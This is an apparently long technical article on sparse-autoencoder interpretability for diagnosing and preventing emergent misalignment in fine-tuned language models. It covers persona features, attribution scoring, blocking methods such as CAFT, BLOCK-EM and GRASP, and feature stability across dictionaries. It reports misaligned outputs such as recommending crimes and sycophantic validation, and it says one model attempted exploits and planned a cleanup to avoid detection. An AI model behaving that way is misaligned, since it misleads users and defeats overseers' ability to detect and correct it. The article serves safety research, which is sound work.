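Steering with the toxic persona feature never made the model get facts wrong, though the bad advice had taught the other models to do so. The feature may explain how the training's effects spread to other subjects, but something else must account for the wrong facts. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

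The features matched differences between the fine-tuned models somewhat better. Feature 55, for sarcasm in fiction, was the most effective at producing absurd answers. It was also more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which gave more absurd answers, than in models trained on subtly wrong advice. But this comparison used only one training run for each dataset, and the team says it has a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour.

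Repairing the model didn't require this feature analysis. Thirty more training steps on 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned code model back to about 0% misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.5% in 35 steps. After the health training, the toxic persona feature was still above its original level, so it can stay raised even when misaligned answers have almost disappeared. It can also rise before they appear.

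### Zeroing the features in open models

Other researchers partly repeated the work on two smaller models with public weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 features and used a different method to make their shortlist. They took the average change in the activation vector just before the model starts its answer, then chose the 200 features whose directions were most similar to it.

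The features found in Llama and Qwen resemble those in GPT-4o. One in Llama activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an evil character, and steering with it made the model propose a nuclear meltdown. Others activate on psychological manipulation, and Qwen has features for sadism, sarcasm and fictional villains.

In each model, they also chose ten features that looked relevant and set them to zero in a single layer, a test that would have revealed the mistake with $p$ and $q$. Misaligned answers became significantly less common, and the answers stayed coherent. This is better evidence than steering that the features contributed to the behaviour, since zeroing a feature only removes activity that was there. Some misaligned answers remained, so the ten features weren't the whole cause.

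Unexpectedly, fine-tuning on good medical advice also strengthened many of the same features, though less than bad advice did. A tentative explanation is that chat training strongly suppresses these features and any further training slightly loosens the suppression. To identify bad training data, one therefore has to compare the rise in such a feature with its rise in a model trained on good data.

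### Features that became less active

The first search considered only features whose activation increased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a search among the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. OpenAI steered the misaligned models positively with these features to see whether restoring a feature would restore good behaviour.

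The feature whose activation fell most, numbered −1, was also the best at restoring good behaviour. Steering with it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. Every other feature that restored good behaviour also increased incoherence. In web text, feature −1 is active on instructions and explanations for consumers. In chats, it is most active at the start of the assistant's reply, and it is more active when the model writes as the assistant than as the user. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. Several other features on this list are active on answers or sensible advice.

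For many of these features, adding the feature to a misaligned model realigned it, but subtracting it from the original model caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned persona features cause misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

If subtracting a feature from a healthy model does little, then losing that feature isn't enough on its own to cause the misbehaviour. The loss might still contribute, for instance by allowing a misaligned persona to dominate once something else activates that persona. A test would be to steer with both kinds of feature at once and check whether the combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

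The way the team chose the features may also exaggerate the contrast between drivers and protectors. They selected the assistant features for how well they repaired misaligned models, and the persona features for how well they corrupted the original model. Wang and colleagues mention this selection bias as a possible reason why the assistant features worked better for repair.

Another of the ten best features for repair responds to obituaries and other sad news. Strengthening it probably helps by giving the model a sombre tone, which makes it less likely to answer like a gleeful villain. It probably doesn't reverse the original damage, since bad car advice is unlikely to corrupt a model by making it less mournful. The assistant feature could also work partly by changing the model's style, making it write clear and practical prose whatever had gone wrong before.

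### Scoring features on pairs of answers

Ranking features by change in activation has two drawbacks. It needs a well-behaved version of the same model for comparison, and a feature's activation can change a lot without affecting the behaviour in question. For example, fine-tuning on health advice will presumably strengthen features for medical vocabulary, whether the advice is good or bad.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use attribution to address both problems. They take a single model that sometimes misbehaves and collect prompts to which it has given both a good and a bad answer. They then estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer.

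Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, and $\bar a$ the average vector over many other prompts. Let $L$ be the loss on the answer, which is high if the model finds the answer improbable, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a_t$. If a feature helped to produce the answer, replacing the vector's component along $d_i$ with its average value should raise the loss. With about 2 million features to score, they estimate the rise to first order, as in attribution patching:

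$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature's direction, and the second measures how far the vector lies from average in that direction. The minus sign makes the score positive for a feature that made the answer more likely. They average $\delta_{i,t}$ over the prompt's tokens and subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one.

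Both answers follow the same prompt, and a language model reads from left to right, so the vectors on the prompt are the same for both. Only the gradient differs. Writing $g'_t$ for the gradient of the good answer, the difference for each token is

$$\delta_{i,t}-\delta'_{i,t}=-\big((g_t-g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Three invented features show what this selects.

| | Distance from average | Slope, bad answer | Slope, good answer | Score, bad answer | Score, good answer | Difference |
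|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Feature B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Feature C | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A might represent the subject of the question. It is highly active, but it makes both answers more likely, so its effects cancel out. Feature C would be the best one to steer with, because a small push makes the bad answer much more likely and the good one less likely. But C was no more active than usual, so it didn't contribute. Only B both favours the bad answer over the good one and differs from its average activation.

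Dupre la Tour and Mossing also distinguish between a gradient alone, which finds the features that could best cause an answer, and attribution, which is meant to find the features that did cause it. They recommend using answers the model wrote itself, since it makes little sense to ask what caused an answer the model would never have given.

Like attribution patching, the formula can fail where the loss levels off. It also misses features that become active only after the answer has begun. Because it uses the vector's whole component along $d_i$ instead of the activation that the encoder computes, overlapping features can affect each other's scores. In the earlier example with three concepts in two dimensions, a vector containing only concept 1 has a component of $-\tfrac12$ along concept 2's direction, so concept 2 could receive a score despite being absent.

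### The two case studies

The first case study used 35 pairs of answers and a model that had become broadly misaligned after being fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. The researchers took the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and looked at the tokens whose output directions best matched each feature's direction. For many features, these were words such as "murdering", "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

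The second used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call undesirable validation. This flaw is closer to the ones developers encounter in practice.

In both cases the researchers compared the 100 features chosen by attribution with the 100 whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They steered the misaligned model away from each feature and the aligned model towards it. In the first study, GPT-5 graded the answers using Wang and colleagues' rubric. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour in both directions, and their average effect was larger. The researchers expect this advantage to grow when fine-tuning teaches a model many things at once, because more features will then change for irrelevant reasons.

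This makes attribution the better way to draw up a shortlist, and it needs only one model. But attribution is meant to find features that did cause the answers, and steering only tests whether they could, so steering isn't quite the right check. A method that selected feature C would do very well on this test. A more direct check would be to replace each shortlisted feature's component with its average, one feature at a time, and measure how much less likely the bad answers become. That would take too much compute for 2 million features but is feasible for 100.

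### One feature for two flaws

The same feature had the largest difference in attribution in both case studies. It was also the most effective for steering an aligned model towards either flaw. It increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. (At least the first figure must be in percentage points, since the aligned model had no misaligned answers to begin with.)

The feature activates on long, emotionally charged political arguments in web text. It promotes tokens such as "outrage", "unacceptable", "revolt" and "EVERYTHING", and steering with it produces aggressive and incendiary answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

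Surprisingly, one feature underlies both recommending crimes and agreeing too readily with a user. Perhaps both flaws begin when the model starts writing for effect rather than with restraint, and then either attacks someone or enthusiastically takes the user's side. If so, removing the feature would fix both.

Alternatively, the feature might be too coarse, combining several concepts, such as hostility, emphasis and flattery, that a wider dictionary would separate. One of these might matter for misalignment and another for validation. Ablating the feature would still reduce both flaws, but it would also remove legitimate uses of those concepts, such as writing a strongly worded complaint at the user's request.

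Steering can't distinguish these possibilities, because adding a coarse direction adds everything in it. The attribution scores do suggest that the feature took part in both flaws, and that the shared result isn't only an effect of strong steering. Training a wider dictionary could show whether the feature splits. If each part then steered towards only one flaw, the original feature was too coarse. If a single part still produced both, a shared cause would be more likely.

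The result also complicates the earlier one. In searching for the source of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues found a toxic persona feature, while Dupre la Tour and Mossing found a provocative one that responds to different kinds of text. The studies selected features differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither gives much reason to think the feature it found is the only source of the flaw. Emergent misalignment probably involves many features, and each search finds the ones that do well on its own test.

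### Searching for an unknown flaw

Both methods start from examples of the bad behaviour, which a developer may not have. Wang and colleagues also tried ranking the features without the 44 questions, using only the changes in activation on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three of the sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone reading those 100 features might have become suspicious without seeing a misaligned answer. The team hasn't shown how to do the steering test in this situation, since it requires knowing which behaviour to grade.

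Researchers at Anthropic, led by Samuel Marks, tested a search of this kind in 2025 with an auditing game in which teams had to find out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden objective. Wang and colleagues report that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the problematic behaviour and trace it to the training data.

This is better evidence than the steering experiments in one respect, because the players didn't know the answer, unlike the researchers who judged the features in the biographies experiment. Finding the responsible training data also provides a check that doesn't depend on the dictionary, since anyone can read the data and see whether it teaches the behaviour. But the features served as clues in this search, and a team can use a feature to find the right documents without showing that the model's misbehaviour depends on that feature or that ablating it would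 fix anything.

Anthropic has since used features to examine its own models before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes trying out features and attribution graphs as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Anthropic published the *System Card* for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the company's interpretability tools found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos*, the model had attempted exploits and designed a "cleanup to avoid detection".

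*Section 4b*, an outside summary of the card, describes how Anthropic searched for such episodes. An automated system sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking reached the 99th percentile of their activation. It then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion summary, adds that Anthropic used gradient attribution to identify which features mattered causally.

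Monitoring is useful even if the features have no effect on the model's behavior, because people can use it to choose which of a vast number of transcripts to read. A percentile cutoff will flag some transcripts even from a well-behaved model, so someone still has to read them. High activation is also ambiguous. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" might respond when the model plans to manipulate someone, when it notices someone else doing so, or when it reads a novel about a con artist. To show that the feature contributed to a particular episode, someone would have to ablate it, rerun the episode many times, and count how often the model still did the same thing.

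## Blocking features while a model is fine-tuned

SHIFT and steering are applied to a model that already has the flaw. Another option is to block the relevant features during fine-tuning, so that the model never learns to depend on them.

A small example shows why the timing matters. Suppose a model outputs $w_t t+w_s s$, where $t$ is the signal for the intended task and $s$ is a spurious cue. In the training data, $t$, $s$ and the correct output are always 1. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally until each is $\tfrac12$. The model is then right on the training data, but it outputs $\tfrac12$ when only the cue is present and the correct output is 0.

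Setting $s$ to zero after training removes that error, but the output on genuine cases falls from 1 to $\tfrac12$, because the model learned only half the weight it needs on $t$. Setting $s$ to zero during training forces the model to get its whole output from $t$, so $w_t$ rises to 1 and $w_s$ stays at 0. The block can then be removed, and the model still ignores the cue. Retraining in SHIFT corrects the weight on $t$ in much the same way, but SHIFT keeps the features at zero whenever the model runs.

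### Projecting directions out

In 2025, Casademunt and other researchers introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. It has five steps.

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, which produces the flaw.
2. Compare the activations of the original and fine-tuned models to find candidate directions. These can be features from a sparse autoencoder or principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.
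3. Judge which of the candidates represent an unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again on the same data, projecting those directions out of the activation vectors on every forward pass.
5. Run the finished model without the projection.

For a direction $d$ of length 1, the projection replaces the vector $x$ with

$$x'=x-(d\cdot x)\,d$$

The computation after this point receives no component along $d$, so training cannot lower the loss by strengthening that part of the vector. As in the example with three concepts, the projection also weakens any concept whose direction overlaps with $d$, but only during training.

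CAFT's success against emergent misalignment depended heavily on whether its directions came from principal components or sparse-autoencoder features. The main test used a coding model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that using principal components reduced the model's misaligned answers roughly tenfold. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) list misaligned answer rates of 0.5% for principal components, 2.4% for features and 4.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Scores on the intended task, writing insecure code, were 84.8%, 87.3% and 93.9%, in the same order. The figures for ordinary fine-tuning seem to come from a separate run, so the exact reductions are uncertain, but the gap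 between principal components and features is large.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning changed many features a little, and the blocking covered only some of them. A principal component captures a large shared change even if a dictionary has no feature for it.

CAFT also had limited success on a different problem, the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that projecting at the middle layer reduced these biases modestly but left substantial bias in every model.

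*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared blocking directions during fine-tuning with ablating them afterwards. Nadaf ran the original model on the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful, then took the main directions in which the activations differed. This required neither a dictionary nor a misaligned model. Projecting these directions out during fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, but projecting them out of the finished model removed only 36% of the misalignment. Projecting out random directions during fine-tuning left the rate at 27.5%.

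As a severe side effect, the model's score for giving the bad advice it was trained to give fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf warns that this score and the misalignment score are not independent, because both come from the same judgement of the answers. Even so, the projection may have stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice at all, and not only from extending it to other subjects. The experiment also used only one model.

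Steering away from a persona during training can make a model more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering along random directions at the same strength did not increase them. In Nadaf's summary of their explanation, training compensates for the subtraction of the persona. The model presumably learns to produce more of the persona to cancel the subtraction, and the excess remains when the steering stops. Projection removes the entire component along the persona direction, so the model cannot offset the removal by producing more.

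### Penalising features instead of removing them

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) left the features in place and added a penalty for strengthening them during fine-tuning. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and a dictionary of about 131,000 features for layer 20.

They first fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice, then searched for features much as Wang and colleagues had, with the same 44 prompts and 10% limit on incoherent answers. They started with the 250 features whose activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most, kept about 80 after a first round of steering, and chose the best 20 after adjusting the steering strength for each.

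Unlike the earlier searches, theirs treats features that rose and features that fell as parts of the same mechanism. Call these two groups $K^+$ and $K^-$. If $f_i$ is a feature's activation in the model during training and $f_i^0$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original on the same text, the penalty for each token is

$$\sum_{i\in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i-f_i^0)^2+\sum_{i\in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i^0-f_i)^2$$

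Training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times the average penalty. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 2 in the original model, a rise to 3 adds 1 to the penalty and a fall to 1 adds nothing. The model can therefore keep using the feature as much as before, which CAFT's projection does not allow during training.

Without the penalty, training on financial advice made 40% of answers misaligned on a separate set of 29 prompts. With $\lambda=1{,}000$ the figure was 21%, with little incoherence. With $\lambda=100{,}000$ it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Training only the layers up to layer 20 worked better, lowering misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence.

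Blocking the same 20 features also reduced misalignment when the bad advice was about other subjects. Averaged over six kinds of training data, a penalty with $\lambda=13{,}000$ cut misalignment by 93%, raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and lowered performance on the intended task by 4.1% of its original value. These side effects are small for such a difficult test, in which the intended task was itself to give bad advice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also describe a set of 42 features that improved performance on the task, but they report the improvement as 40% in one place and 25% in another.

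Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 that had changed most helped only partly, so the steering tests improved the selection. When the researchers varied the number of penalised features, misalignment dropped sharply at about 13. The three features added just before the drop had only a weak effect by themselves, so blocking misalignment seems to depend on penalising enough features at once.

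### How the misalignment returned

These results come from training for one epoch (one pass through the data). When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two epochs with $\lambda=3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again.

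The two-weight example shows how this might happen if it includes a second copy of the cue, $s'$, which is also always 1 in the training data. Without a block, all three weights rise to $\tfrac13$, and the model outputs $\tfrac23$ when only the cue is present. Blocking $s$ lets the other two weights rise to $\tfrac12$, so the error falls only from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac12$. If the model is slower to learn from the second copy, the block will look successful at first and fail later.

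The researchers considered three possible explanations for the second route. One is that the features may have changed meaning during training, so that the penalty was aimed at the wrong thing. The dictionary still reconstructed the vectors well, which they count as evidence against this explanation, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature kept its meaning.

To test whether the layers after layer 20 had learned to produce the misalignment themselves, the researchers froze those layers during training. The misalignment still returned. They also used activation patching, replacing the misaligned model's vector at layer 20 with the original model's for each token it wrote. Misaligned answers fell to 0%, although the patching left the later layers unchanged. Those layers therefore could not produce the misalignment without something they received from layer 20.

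The remaining possibility is that the earlier layers had begun to carry the misalignment through other directions at layer 20. A second search found 20 more features there that could steer the behaviour, though only about 60% as effectively as the first set. Repeating the training with 100 features blocked, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment lower but did not show whether blocking any fixed set would be enough. The misalignment could also pass through the error term, which the penalty doesn't affect.

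So the first 20 features were part of the mechanism, but it could also form elsewhere. Correcting a faulty line of software doesn't make the same fault appear on another line, but fine-tuning keeps changing the model, and training on the bad advice still reinforces any change that makes such advice more likely. A set of features that locates the flaw in one trained model may therefore not locate it in another model trained on the same data.

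Nadaf reports an exception in which misalignment did not return in a second epoch with the projection in place, but the projection had also prevented the model from learning its task.

### Finding the direction in the weight update

CAFT and BLOCK-EM both choose which direction to block by looking for an unwanted concept or behaviour. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to find the direction without a dictionary or labelled examples. They use LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a simple correction, $\Delta W$, to each weight matrix.

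Their method, GRASP, assumes that each training example pushes the weights in two ways, one that teaches the task and one that teaches a spurious attribute, such as a malicious persona. The spurious push must have nearly the same direction for every example, while the task must involve many different skills, as writing insecure code does when it includes both leaving passwords in the program and mishandling database queries. The spurious push must also be strong, which the researchers expect when the original model has no reason to associate the attribute with the task.

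Added up over thousands of examples, the spurious pushes should then form the largest single component of $\Delta W$. Singular value decomposition finds this component as a pair of unit vectors, $v$ for what the matrix reads and $u$ for what it writes. If $u_S$ and $v_S$ are the true spurious directions, the researchers prove that

$$|u\cdot u_S|\,|v\cdot v_S|\ \ge\ 1-\frac{2m}{a\sqrt r}-\text{noise}$$

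Here $a$ is the average strength of the spurious push, $m$ is the size of the average task push, and $r$ is the number of directions over which the task is spread. The noise shrinks as the dataset grows. If the spurious push is five times as strong and the task covers 16 directions, the bound is 0.9 before noise, so the match is close. If the two are equally strong and the task covers only one direction, the bound is $-1$, which guarantees nothing.

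GRASP then discards the first fine-tuned model and starts again. At every step it removes the identified component from the gradient $G$ of each weight matrix:

$$G'=G-(u^\top G v)\,uv^\top$$

This prevents the matrix from learning to write $u$ in response to $v$, but leaves the existing weights and activations alone. If the original model used the persona for something legitimate, the fine-tuned model can still do so.

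On the insecure-code test, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to 0% and scored 92.3% on the task after three epochs, better than either version of CAFT. When the researchers instead blocked a direction found from labelled answers, 0.6% of answers were misaligned after one epoch and 3.3% after two, so the blocked behaviour returned here too. With GRASP, the rate stayed at zero after two and three epochs.

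The researchers ran two further tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. One used bad medical advice, and the other used financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. All three repairs in the table use directions taken from the weight update. The political score runs from 0 for left to 1 for right and was 0.336 before fine-tuning. The two task scores run from 0 to 5.

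| Method | Misaligned answers (medical) | Medical task | Political lean | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Projection during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Projection after training | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP has the best overall balance, but the medical differences are a handful of answers out of 800. Projection during training barely affected the political drift. It also removed less of either flaw than projection after training did, which is the opposite of what Nadaf found.

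The financial result is also ambiguous. The original model scored 1.69 on financial content, so ordinary fine-tuning had made it much worse at the task. GRASP may have scored better on both measures because the model learned less from the posts. Blocking some other large component of the update would help to rule this out, but the baselines don't include that comparison.

Every weight update has a largest component, whether or not it is spurious, so the algorithm would block something even when its assumptions fail. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply in that case. They suggest inspecting the component first, which requires the human judgement that the method was meant to avoid. In the biographies experiment, profession and gender were each a single distinction that predicted the label perfectly, so the largest component could easily have mixed the two.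 SHIFT could separate them because a person could interpret the features.

It also matters whether a direction comes from weights or activations. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weight gradient instead of the activations, misalignment hardly changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7%. This wasn't a test of GRASP, because the directions came from activations and only two kinds of weight matrix were trained. But it does mean a direction that locates a flaw in the activations may be useless for choosing which weight changes to block.

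## Whether a second dictionary finds the same features

Training a dictionary starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Two researchers whose setups differ only in the seed can end up with different features. If one traces a flaw to a feature that the other's dictionary lacks, it is unclear whether the feature is part of the model or a by-product of the dictionary's training.

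### Matching features

The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so researchers match features across dictionaries by direction rather than by index. Since every direction has length 1, the cosine similarity of two features is their dot product $d_i\cdot d'_j$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers usually count two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

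Chance matches at a cosine of 0.7 are very rare. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, no feature had a partner at that threshold. But 0.7 is a lenient threshold for ablation. Suppose a flaw lies along $d$ and the nearest feature in the second dictionary has a cosine of 0.7 with it. Projecting out that feature lowers the flaw's readout from 1 to $1-0.7^2=0.51$, so about half of the flaw remains.

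There are two ways to pair the features. One-to-one matching gives every feature its own counterpart and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Many-to-one matching pairs each feature with its nearest counterpart, even if another feature is already paired with it. The choice hardly matters in practice, since the sets of matched features overlapped by 98% when Gerasimov and colleagues tried both.

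### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features one-to-one twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder directions, the rows of $W_e$ that help determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

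Two dictionaries of 32,768 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Their training used the same text in the same order, and only the random seed differed. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30%.

Training more dictionaries only slowly reduces the share of features found in just one of them. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary were in none of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this decline levelled off above zero.

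The unshared features were harder to explain on average, but some had very good explanations. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary has a similarity of only 0.10 and responds to characters inside longer words. So the fact that a feature is easy to interpret gives little assurance that a second dictionary would contain it.

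Overlap decreased as dictionaries got wider or had more features active at once, and increased with longer training. ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its published collection, started from the same seed, so comparing those dictionaries gives little evidence of how much the seed matters.

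### Changing the size

Researchers also have to choose the dictionary's width, and no value is obviously correct. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, trained at the same place in GPT-2, to find out whether any dictionary was complete and whether the features could be broken down further.

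To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. The error fell if the feature added information the smaller dictionary lacked, and rose if the smaller dictionary already covered that information, because the reconstruction then included it twice. Features with no counterpart above 0.7 tended to reduce the error and the rest tended to increase it. This gives the threshold some empirical support, though the team used 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B.

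The dictionary of 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the dictionary of 768 have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it. When this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises by 0.59, twice the increase in the larger dictionary's error. Of the 1,536 features, 657 have no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, and they show the same pattern on average. If a flaw depended on one of them, someone searching the smaller dictionary would find no feature for it, because much of the information would be in the error term.

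A larger dictionary also changes the features found in the smaller one, partly through feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite an example from Bricken and colleagues, in which a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters) splits into three in a larger dictionary, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Sometimes, in what researchers call absorption, the general feature remains but no longer fires where a specific one does.

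Separate concepts can also merge into one feature. Leask and colleagues imagine objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could learn six features, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary could learn all nine combinations and activate only one. The L1 penalty is lower for the larger dictionary's solution. If "blue" and "square" are directions at right angles, each with strength 1, the small dictionary's penalty is $1+1=2$. The larger dictionary has a single "blue square" direction, $(d_{\text{blue}}+d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt2$, so it gives the same reconstruction with one activation of $\sqrt2$ and a penalty of about 1.41.

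Suppose the flaw is that a model reacts to blue when it should not. The small dictionary has one feature to ablate, while the large one has three, and ablating those three would also remove information about shape. Matching features would not reveal this difference, because the cosine between "blue" and "blue square" is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$, just high enough for the usual rule to count them as the same feature.

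To see whether real features are combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

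The meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is partial. A feature that can be broken down may still be the right unit for a repair if later layers respond to the combination rather than to its parts. But the result undermines the hope that widening a dictionary eventually leads to the model's basic units.

### Ninety-six dictionaries

An average overlap does not tell an investigator whether one particular feature would turn up again. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated this for each feature by training 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and only the starting weights differed. For every feature in one dictionary, they calculated

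$$\hat p_i=\frac{\text{number of other dictionaries containing a match for feature } i}{95}$$

where a match is any feature whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with $d_i$.

The average of $\hat p_i$ was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, and a separate group reappeared in almost none. The team calls features with $\hat p_i\ge0.95$ stable and those with $\hat p_i\le0.05$ unstable. One table lists 52% of features as stable and 10% as unstable, while another, apparently for the same setup, lists 45% and 8%. On the first pair of figures, 38% of features lie between the two cutoffs. These would have to reappear roughly 60% of the time on average for the overall mean to be 0.75, so the features don't split cleanly into stable and unstable groups.

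To test whether stable or unstable features matter more, the team set random selections of each to zero. Unstable features are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still had a much larger effect on both the reconstruction and the model's prediction of the next token. This result is less reassuring about rare flaws than about ordinary text, because a feature that matters on one input in 10,000 would barely affect an average over all tokens.

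Unstable features typically detect fragments of spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones typically detect phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone. A feature for a concept like sarcasm or gender is therefore more likely to be stable than one for a piece of a word, at least in GPT-2.

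Longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The team also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable group almost disappeared, although many features still got high scores for automated interpretability. Retraining a dictionary can thus expose a problem that someone reading the features would miss.

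### Why 30% and 75% are not comparable

The 75% from Gerasimov and colleagues looks far better than the 30% from Paulo and Belrose, but Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match. They also used a smaller model, a dictionary one eighth as wide, and the residual stream instead of an MLP layer. Averaging over 95 comparisons does not explain the gap, because the mean of $\hat p_i$ equals the average share of features that have a match in another dictionary.

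Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, give some idea of how much the definition of a match matters. They trained ordinary TopK dictionaries on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds. Under 10% of the features matched across seeds by decoder direction, and under 2% met the stricter definition that also uses the encoder.

Lim and colleagues worked on the same layer of the same model and found that 64% of one dictionary's features had matches in both of two others. Their dictionaries were half as wide and were all trained on the data in the same order, which they say probably makes matching easier. Among features that matched in both of the other dictionaries or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million training tokens to 76% after a billion.

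| Study | Vectors from | Features | Definition | Found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP layer | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP layer | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder | about 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Decoder, in two other dictionaries | 64% |
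| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder | under 2% |

The stability of sparse autoencoders depends on the model, layer, width and training method. Anyone deciding how far to trust a located feature therefore needs a stability figure for that combination.

### The same space with different features

When a feature fails to reappear, the second dictionary may have missed the information, or it may have divided the same information up differently. Suppose one seed finds the three axes $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, and another finds

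$$u_1=\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad u_2=\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad u_3=\tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

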